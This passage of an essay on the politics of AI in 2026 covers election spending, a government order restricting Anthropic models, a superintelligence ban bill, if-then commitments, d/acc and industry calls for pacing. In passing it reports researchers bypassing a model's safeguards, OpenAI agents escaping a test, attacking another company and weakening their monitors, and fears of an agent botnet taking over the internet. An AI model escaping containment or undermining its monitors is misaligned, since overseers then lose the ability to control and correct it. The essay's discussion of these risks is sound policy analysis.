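The success rates are misleading because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. A group that backed 40 certain winners and lost seven of eight close races would still have a record of 41 wins in 48 races.

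The networks fought hardest over Bores, a New York legislator who had written the state's AI law and was running for Congress. Colorado Politics' *AI is already reshaping US politics at every level* (2026) called the race a proxy battle between OpenAI and Anthropic. Public First backed him and spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future, but he lost the Democratic primary in June. The victory then cost Leading the Future donations. Brockman had already given $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but he backed out after a backlash among OpenAI employees. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not donate again.

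Both networks mostly stayed out of the general election. By The Intercept's count in late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. One exception was South Carolina, where a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Republican senator Darline Graham (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Graham still lost, although Trump had carried the state by 18 points.

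### What donations say about beliefs

Neither network wants to stop AI, and Bloomberg described both as "unabashed promoters of AI". The most expensive political fight over AI that year was therefore about how strictly to regulate it, not whether to build it. This does not match how either camp portrays its opponents. The "doomers" whom Sacks and Andreessen attack include a company racing to build better models, and the "accelerationists" of Leading the Future say they want a federal law.

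Donations are better evidence of what people want from the government than of what they think AI will do. Anthropic's gifts and Andreessen's could each come from conviction or from commercial interest. Brockman's withdrawal shows that OpenAI's staff had influence over him, but it doesn't show that he had changed his mind. Some donations are not public, because Leading the Future's nonprofit arm can run advertisements without naming its donors.

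A candidate's views are even harder to infer from a donor's. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids". The donors may still have benefited. Blocking a bill takes fewer votes than passing one, so a network that opposes strict rules can gain from a sympathetic hearing, even from politicians it hasn't persuaded.

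### Did AI decide votes?

AI has rarely been a deciding issue in elections, and mostly in local contests. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue, compared with 22% for the economy. Yet in exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. The difference comes largely from the questions, because a voter who cares most about prices can also call data centres a major factor when a pollster brings them up, especially if the voter blames them for a higher electricity bill.

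Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic campaign advertising, and one advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. But after the Democrats' sweeping victory, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

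Voters were clearest about data centres. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 local measures went against them. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Cato Institute, 2026) adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. These results are therefore poor evidence of a national vote to slow AI.

Opponents of data centres disagree about what is wrong with them. Hot Air's *The Two Trillion Dollar Question* (2026) quotes Rogé Karma of The Atlantic on the Democrats' competing plans. Some wanted data centres to pay for their own electricity, others wanted local approval or an end to tax breaks, and a few campaigned for complete moratoriums. Hashim reports a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity. People worried about their electricity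 bills could slow American AI more than the 2023 pause letter did, although companies might build elsewhere.

This coalition would be easy to divide. Early in 2026 the Trump administration had reportedly drafted a voluntary compact under which AI companies would cover the full cost of generating their data centres' power, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. Such a deal might satisfy people who object to higher bills, but it wouldn't address fears of extinction.

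### Washington against the states

Much of the lobbying concerns preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In mid-2025 Senate Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn made a deal with Senator Ted Cruz on this moratorium but backed out in less than 24 hours, which killed the moratorium, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* In November Trump revived the idea, demanding "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", quoted in Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity* (2025). He also signed an executive order to limit state rules.

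Federal preemption of state AI laws fits awkwardly with the accelerationists' philosophy. Andreessen's argument against central planning implies that 50 states trying different laws should learn more than one Congress. He could answer that the states' experiments aren't really separate. A company that sells one model nationwide has to satisfy the strictest state, so California's rules can end up applying in Texas. That is a good argument about rules for training frontier models, but a much weaker one about rules for how a local hospital or employer uses AI, since those can differ from state to state without forcing anyone to build a different model.

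Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a law with mandatory testing, government approval for the most powerful models and narrower preemption. Trump would still have to sign it, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that it would need 60 votes in the Senate.

### The government withdraws a model

The Trump administration's conduct shows how little the label "accelerationist" helps to predict policy. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't reliably identify foreign nationals in real time, so it blocked all users, according to Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*. The order lasted until 30 June. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*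 (2026) confirmed that Anthropic then restored public access to Fable, but restored Mythos only for American organisations the government had approved.

Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to look for security flaws in software. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. The company wrote that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to everyone. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

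An administration that favours rapid development recalled a leading model, and Anthropic, a company known for its warnings about AI, objected. Neither was necessarily being inconsistent. The administration was worried about hacking and foreign access, while Anthropic considered its product safe enough. The recall may also have reflected hostility to Anthropic, since the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March and the two were already in court. But OpenAI also limited the release of a new model at the government's request that month, so hostility to Anthropic can't fully explain the recall.

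The episode also weakens Andreessen's claim that no government could control AI. A single letter took down a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. This worked because the company could switch off access, which nobody can do once people have downloaded a model to their own computers. The order also restricted use rather than training. Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* reported that Commerce lifted it after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future models. The department reserved the right to reconsider. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported that critics said the shutdown had given Chinese developers time to catch up, an objection accelerationists usually direct at decelerationists.

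### Sanders and Bannon

The Pro-Human Assembly brought Sanders and Bannon together in Washington in September 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, hosted the conference for nearly 300 people. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), an NPR report, shows that both men think a few technology executives are making decisions for everyone else, and that neither trusts them to do it. Sanders complained that the public had had "virtually no input", and Bannon called the executives' arrogance "overwhelming".

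Bannon and Sanders disagree about China, and not only about tactics. Bannon wanted to keep American technology from China and remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories. A government could in principle do this and still negotiate the treaty Sanders wants, since the United States signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting what the Soviets could buy. But a pause that each side can verify requires inspectors and some trust between scientists, and Bannon's policy would make both harder to get.

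Sanders and Bannon may fear different things. Sanders spoke of machines escaping human control, while Bannon told the audience, "We're not doomers." In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a free-market conservative shares Sanders's worries about jobs, privacy and the power of Silicon Valley. But the writer is reluctant to call for new regulations at all, and so expects to disagree with Sanders over remedies.

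### A bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders soon proposed a remedy. On 23 September he and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The sponsors' announcement, carried in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets out its main terms:

- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence
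- a pause on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has safety rules in place
- up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break the law, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies
- an American foreign policy of seeking a worldwide ban

The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains" or can destroy or disempower humanity. Lawyers could argue for years about the first criterion, because current models can prove famous conjectures and still struggle with messy office work. To apply the second, regulators would have to recognise an ability that nobody can safely test in full.

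The ban is permanent, unlike the conditional one in the October 2025 statement. Because the American pause would begin before any treaty, Sacks's warning about China applies more to this bill than to Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had already raised the same objection to a moratorium.

Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrain. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks a catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the present path. The article considered the bill unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress of the time. The Democrats' victory improves its chances, but a ban would still need the signature of a president who opposes slowing down.

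### Accelerationists and safety researchers against Anthropic

The oddest alliance formed on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories include Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, and Verdon, the founder of e/acc, whose signature Constantin (2026) highlighted in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the environmentalist Bill McKibben also signed.

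The statement's wording makes this possible. It attributes the warning about AI escaping control to Anthropic, so a signatory can condemn the company's hypocrisy without sharing the fear. The phrase "self-serving regulation" also lets people who think Anthropic wants too little regulation sign beside people who think it wants too much. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the statement, alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. But Sacks blames the company for encouraging state laws.

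The charge about safety pledges has the firmest support. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said that Anthropic's leaders warned of extinction in public while boasting to investors that self-improvement was their competitive advantage. The company's share filing describes each version of Claude helping to build the next as a possible advantage. That shows Anthropic is racing, but not that its warnings are insincere, since a company can try to win a race it believes is dangerous.

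The statement's signatories share an opponent but ask for no particular policy, unlike Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers, who wanted the same law. If Anthropic shut down, Soares would want OpenAI and Google to stop next, but Verdon presumably would not.

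## Middle positions and how each would set the speed

Unlike the signatories of the statement against Anthropic, anyone who proposes a middle position has to say how fast AI should develop, or at least who or what should set the speed.

People can reconcile two opposed positions in at least five ways. They can settle on a point between the two, treat different technologies differently, base the decision on evidence, change who decides, or reject an assumption both sides share.

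| Way to reconcile | Proposal | What accelerationists get | What decelerationists get | What sets the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the difference | An intermediate pace | Development continues | It takes longer | Negotiation |
| Treat technologies differently | d/acc | Fast progress on most technologies | Defences come first | Whether a technology helps defenders more than attackers |
| Let evidence decide | If-then commitments | No delay until a danger appears | Safeguards or a halt once it does | Tests of what models can do |
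| Change who decides | Public-interest AI | Public investment and wider access | Companies no longer decide alone | Public bodies |
| Reject a shared assumption | Safety as part of progress | Progress remains the goal | Safety counts towards it | How soon engineers can control a hazard |
| Reject a shared assumption | AI as normal technology | No special limits on building models | Serious work on risks wherever people use AI | How fast institutions can adapt |

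Suppose a company finishes a model that can design a vaccine in weeks instead of a year. The model can also use what it has learned about how viruses infect cells to suggest changes that would make a virus spread more easily. Each proposal would have the company handle the model differently.

### Splitting the difference

The simplest compromise is a speed between the ones the two camps want. If one side wanted to release the vaccine model today and the other wanted to wait ten years, they might agree to wait five. Pacing, the compromise that is being tried, is partly of this kind, since it would slow the growth of capabilities without halting it.

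A position isn't correct just because it lies between two others. If two sailors disagree about whether to pass a rock on the left or the right, steering between their courses hits the rock. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who seek a middle ground between the guide's view and "AI 2027" may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", because each view has its own account of how technology changes society. They also think their own position may be the moderate one, since they compare AI to electricity. Where the middle lies depends on which extremes people start from, so either camp could move it by demanding more.

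A midpoint can still be the best choice if a partial delay brings partial protection. Suppose the right delay is equally likely to be zero or ten years, and the harm grows with the square of the error. Waiting five years then causes 25 units of harm in either case, while choosing either extreme causes 0 or 100, an average of 50.

But suppose instead that there is an even chance that the model is already safe, and that otherwise only a full ten years of work would prevent a catastrophe. If each year of delay does 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe does 100, the expected harm is 50 from releasing the model now, 55 from waiting five years, and 10 from waiting ten. The five-year compromise is the worst option because it adds the harm of delay without making a catastrophe less likely.

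Delaying the vaccine model by five years would be valuable if governments used the time to build vaccine factories and outbreak detection systems. If nobody prepared, the delay would only postpone the danger, and people would die for lack of vaccines in the meantime.

There is also a political reply to the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor consider common ground on policy more important than shared beliefs, and a rule that both camps accept is more likely to survive a change of government. That is a good reason to look for an agreement, but the camps could agree on something other than an average speed.

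### Building the defences first

In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. If both kinds will arrive eventually, their order may matter more than their dates. A world that can make vaccines quickly before anyone can engineer a plague is much safer than one that gains these abilities in the opposite order, even if both have the same technologies 20 years later.

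Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned this idea into a programme in November 2023. Fortune (2023) described his 10,000-word essay as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin revised the programme a little over a year later in *d/acc* (2025). The "d" stands for several words, mainly "defensive", "decentralized", "democratic" and "differential".

Buterin defends the combination by describing what happens when people drop one part. Without the emphasis on defence, everyone gets stronger weapons, until there is a catastrophe or somebody takes permanent power by offering protection. Without decentralisation, the authority in charge may be the source of the danger. As an example, he cites the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of technology, and whoever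 cheats gets ahead. He concedes that restraint has sometimes worked, as with nuclear weapons so far, but doesn't think it can work forever.

His best example of a defensive technology is clean indoor air. He imagines a new virus in 2042, when most buildings have good filters and people carry pocket devices that detect it. Suppose an infected person would normally infect three others and filters cut that to 1.5. If 60% of infected people wear masks or stay home, and so infect 60% fewer people, the average falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.96. Each case now causes less than one new case, so the outbreak shrinks before anyone has a vaccine.

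Filters also work against viruses that nobody has identified yet, and they are hard to use as a weapon. Few technologies favour defence so clearly. A missile shield protects a country, but it also lets that country attack others with less fear of retaliation. The vaccine model also has dual uses, and whether it helps defenders more than attackers depends on what else the defenders have. It would probably favour defence where buildings have filters and factories can produce a new vaccine within weeks, but an attacker could benefit first in a city with neither. A supporter of d/acc would therefore pay for filters and factories now and give vaccine laboratories early access to the model. But somebody would have to decide which laboratories qualify, which is hard to do without a central authority.

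Buterin found one criticism of his 2023 essay especially compelling: if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there isn't enough time to build all these defences, so people must also slow the dangerous technology. In 2025 he responded with two measures, the milder of which is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. A laboratory would have to pay if an AI took over its DNA synthesisers to make a virus, so it would have a strong reason to secure them.

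If liability were not enough, Buterin would want to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an authorisation every week. At the growth rate Gan assumes, a lab would need roughly 20 to 40 months to make up such a loss. The signatures would apply to every chip or none, so no government could quietly exempt its army. This is an advantage over rules based on training costs, which Buterin thinks go out of date quickly. But the switch would also shut down vaccine researchers, and it would give three institutions enormous power, which conflicts with his programme's aim of decentralisation.

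Buterin considers both measures stopgaps, because something that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years. In the long run he relies on people choosing to build defensive technology. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a post on LessWrong, objects that this requires a culture that approves only the right inventions, outlasts its founders and resists financial incentives. Buterin's answer is public funding for useful projects that can't easily make money. That could pay for better air filters, but it wouldn't stop a company from selling something dangerous at a profit.

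### Letting tests decide

An if-then commitment lets people act together without agreeing on a forecast. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model shows a specific dangerous capability, and to delay the model if those safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky calls this an "appealing compromise" between people who expect the capability soon and people who expect it much later or never. The first group expects to get important safeguards soon, and the second expects the commitment to require little more than testing. Neither group has to move towards the other's forecast, so the objection to midpoints doesn't apply.

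Karnofsky's main example is close to the vaccine model. He calls the capability that triggers a promise a tripwire, and here it is the ability to give a malicious person good enough advice to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and suggests a threshold of about a 10% chance of success. Once a model crosses it, the developer may offer the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A company that can't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

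Under this rule the company would test its vaccine model and release it normally if it fell well short of the tripwire. Otherwise it might block dangerous requests from the public and give approved laboratories more access, so vaccine research could continue. The wording of the tripwire would matter, because a model that helped an expert virologist make a virus more contagious might be of no use to a novice, and would then pass a test designed around novices.

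The tests are difficult because researchers cannot ask volunteers to make and release a plague. They can instead have novices carry out similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe, or give a model quick written questions. Laboratory trials are more informative but need many people. If each of 20 novices had a 10% chance of success, the chance that all would fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so a company could see all 20 fail even though the model had reached the tripwire. It would need 29 novices to bring that chance below 5%.

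Anthropic ran into this problem. It adopted the first company policy of this kind in September 2023 and promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. According to Anthropic (2026), the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests about weapons, which it activated with other safeguards in May 2025. But its models began passing most of the quick biology tests. Anthropic could then no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, though the results didn't show that it was high either. A large laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic used the stricter safeguards anyway, but this "zone of ambiguity" left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to do the same.

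On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy, which now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

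Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor moved ahead without similar ones. Eleven other companies have adopted comparable policies. If all 12 had such a clause, and each company were 95% likely not to be the first to lower its safeguards, the chance that none did so would be only 0.95¹², or 54%.

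Williams and Freund also explain that if announcing that its model has crossed a line would force a company to stop, the company has a reason not to announce it. They disliked the change at first but came to think that an honest, weaker policy was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and agreed to publish regular reports on risk. Still, the promise to stop was what decelerationists got from the original bargain. Greater openness only partly makes up for losing it, especially since METR later found that one of Anthropic's reports understated how fast the company's research was accelerating.

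*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, another LessWrong post, asks what tripwires people would have chosen in 2020. It suggests that deceptive behaviour would have been one, and that AI has since crossed or nearly crossed such lines without causing a pause. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) makes a similar complaint about skeptics. He recalls that 20 years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have said they would pay attention once AI agents escaped containment and conspired to hack websites. He writes that this has now happened, but people keep inventing new conditions. Writing the conditions down in advance is supposed to prevent this, but it can't if the company that wrote them can also change them.

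A reader of *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* described the approach as racing to the brink and hoping people can stop there. Karnofsky partly anticipated this objection by suggesting that safeguards be triggered while a model is still some distance from the tripwire, and he never thought voluntary promises would be enough. In 2024 he imagined the tests might be mature enough for regulation in as little as two years. According to Anthropic, though, the tests were still inconclusive and governments had moved slowly.

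### Giving the public control

Supporters of public-interest AI want to change who decides how fast AI develops. In a modest version, governments and universities build models and computing centres for purposes that companies neglect. Swiss public institutions released an open language model called Apertus in September 2025, and California enacted a law that month to begin planning a public computing cluster. In a stronger version, a public body licenses or owns the most powerful models.

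Public control can speed technology up as well as slow it down. In 2020 the American government paid companies to manufacture Covid vaccines before the trials had finished, accepting that it might have to throw the doses away. A public health agency could similarly use the vaccine model, starting with diseases of poor countries, which offer companies little profit, and confining research on dangerous viruses to secure laboratories.

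This would require skilled officials, steady funding and a government that people trust. The polls show little agreement on whom to trust, and the sudden order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 won't have reassured everyone. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and he expects governments to exempt them from any safety rules. A state that restricted the vaccine model might keep an unrestricted copy for its own weapons programme, which is a reasonable fear given that the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme.

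Accelerationists and decelerationists could both support public control and then be disappointed by it, because a legislature might vote to stop or to race. Public control addresses the complaint that a few executives are deciding for everyone, but it doesn't settle what the right decision is.

### Counting safety as progress

Jason Crawford, the founder of The Roots of Progress, which promotes technological progress, rejects the idea that safety and progress are opposites. In a draft essay, *Towards a philosophy of safety*, he writes that industry has made people safer from famine, storms and disease while creating new hazards such as car crashes and toxic chemicals. He calls these hazards the best argument against a heedless approach to progress. On this view, a safer car is as much an advance as a faster one. In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, he argues that people should treat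 the dangers of AI as problems they can solve, which rules out both complacency and despair.

The speed then depends on how soon engineers can bring a particular hazard under control. Biologists set a precedent in 1974, when leading researchers asked their colleagues to halt certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They agreed at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975 that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The company with the vaccine model might similarly hold it back until engineers had removed the model's information on how to make viruses more dangerous, or had built filters that withstood attempts to bypass them.

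Crawford told readers of the Progress Forum that AI safety is a real issue but "mostly a job for the technologists and founders" who build the technology. He added, in an exchange preserved in *All of James Babcock's Comments + Replies*, that scenarios of a sudden leap in AI's power are extremely difficult to reason about. His approach works best when a hazard is apparent early and the people who can fix it have good reasons to do so. The biologists of 1974 were a small group of academics, few of whom stood to lose much money by waiting. An AI company that waited the same few months might lose its market to a rival. Crawford's principle gives both camps a goal they can accept, but it offers little guidance when the safest choice for the public would hurt the company.

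### Treating AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool. They reject the assumption, common in both camps, that it will become a superhuman agent. They expect its effects to take decades because, after a laboratory invents a method, companies have to build products, workers have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change.

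Hospitals show why this can be slow. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its developer tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious about the next tool, however capable it is.

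Narayanan and Kapoor therefore worry less about how fast companies improve their models than about how people use them. They favour resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

The events of 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption. The measured economic gains have been small, and the historian Lee Vinsel (2026) reported in November, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, that people were taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". Narayanan and Kapoor also said in advance that a new breakthrough shouldn't count against their view, because they expect slow effects even when capabilities advance quickly.

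The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, illustrates that distinction. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced it with Claude in November 2026. According to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, the proof is 17 million lines long, so reading it at 1,000 lines a day would take about 47 years. The mathematician Terence Tao said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." Mathematicians could not yet use the proof to understand anything else, but it was further evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast for scientific discovery was too slow.

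Narayanan and Kapoor's view of control has held up less well. In 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". OpenAI's agents have since escaped a test, attacked another company and weakened the systems that monitored them. Narayanan and Kapoor could blame poor engineering, and better isolation might have prevented some of this. But if leading companies keep getting control wrong, it is hard in practice.

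It is unclear whether AI's need to learn from the real world will limit self-improvement, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A footnote to the joint statement in Asterisk quotes them as accepting that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. AI now speeds up research at Anthropic, but people still take part, and an August 2026 essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* argues that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

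The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's account of jobs but not their confidence about risks. They answered him in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. This is a serious problem in the vaccine case, because a new vaccine has to be tested and manufactured before it helps anyone, while a terrorist can skip the trials. Slow adoption could therefore delay the model's benefits more than its harm.

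Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker needs more than a pathogen design. An attack also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make these harder to get through measures such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which they recommend. Suppose an attack has four stages, including design and buying materials, and an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The overall chance is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. An AI model that guaranteed success at the design stage would double it to 12.5%. If screening then cut the chance of getting the materials from 50% to 10%, the overall chance would fall to 2.5%, lower than before the model existed. The calculation is less reassuring if the AI also teaches practical skills, helps the attacker evade screening, or leads many more people to try.

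Screening would also help against attackers who never use AI, and it wouldn't depend on keeping the model secret. Kapoor and Narayanan say that freely downloadable models are at most months behind the best ones, so restrictions gain little time. They would accept modest measures that give defenders a head start, such as testing before release. But they fear that a serious attempt to contain dangerous capabilities would lead to licences for every powerful model and limits on what researchers can publish.

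They admit that resilience requires a lot from governments. Legislators have to fund it, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies have to improve their defences. Writing an order to one AI company is much easier. The federal government has a poor record on this kind of work, so a policy of releasing the vaccine model and relying on resilience could easily turn into releasing it without the defences. Even with good defences, a society can recover from an attack only if enough people and institutions survive it.

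## Pacing the frontier: the 2026 attempt at a compromise

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies backed pacing, a compromise that would slow their own work so that safety research could keep up. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In January he criticised people who demanded "extreme actions" against AI, but by September he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

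### From a "brake pedal" to an open letter

The campaign began on 4 June with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The essay predicted enormous benefits if AI learned to build its own successors, but warned that people might lose control of the result. MacDailyNews' *Anthropic urges AI industry to develop ‘brake pedal’ as self-improving systems approach* (2026) names Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro as its public advocates. The Council on Foreign Relations read the essay as a call for multilateral arms control. Within a week, Amodei had called for mandatory tests of frontier models and for government power to block dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

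Skeptics noticed the essay's timing. Scientific American pointed out that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing only days before. Futurism added that a halt would cement the lead of Anthropic, whose models many people already considered the best. It also quoted Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, who wrote that Anthropic had shown only faster coding, "entirely under human control". METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that more than coding had changed. Marcus was right, though, that people still directed the work.

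On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said companies might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden around some of these new capability levels".

A week later, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) makes clear that they were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

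*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list, shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Google and Meta are far larger companies but supplied fewer than a quarter of the signatories. About a quarter of all signatories stayed anonymous.

Because the letter asked for the ability to slow down rather than an actual slowdown, people with different forecasts could sign it. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, divide the letter's case into three claims: that companies are close to automating AI research, that automation would be seriously risky, and that being able to slow it down is a good way to deal with the risk. They consider all three uncertain, so they favour preparations that would do little harm if the danger proved overblown. They also think good preparation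 might let AI advance faster than it does today. Their approach makes the letter easy to support, but it postpones the hardest decision, which is when to slow down.

### A researcher walks out

Jacob Coxon was among the signatories. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and left the industry, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, though he did not accuse them of faking it. In his view, researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He urged them to demand different conditions, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic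 researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he thought slowing the race might take pacing agreements or a temporary ban on some advances.

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His warning is therefore hard to dismiss as an attempt to raise the company's value, although he still owned a stake in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, so his resignation is evidence only of the pressure inside the labs and of what he feared it would lead to.

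Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety at frontier labs since 2023, and cited Hubinger's support as one thing that set this one apart.

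### Why now and not in 2023?

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

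He still believes that pausing in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. Studying alignment on them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models have many of the faults that researchers need to understand. If pacing delayed critical levels of AI by a year or two, and researchers used that time to work on alignment, he thinks they could greatly reduce the danger.

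This is a sensible argument about research, and it fits the formal models in which a later delay achieves more because people learn more from stronger systems. It is less convincing about legislation, inspection and diplomacy, which also take time and could have begun in 2023 without capable AI models. Amodei complains that laws take a long time to pass, and a government that had spent three years training evaluators would find pacing much easier now.

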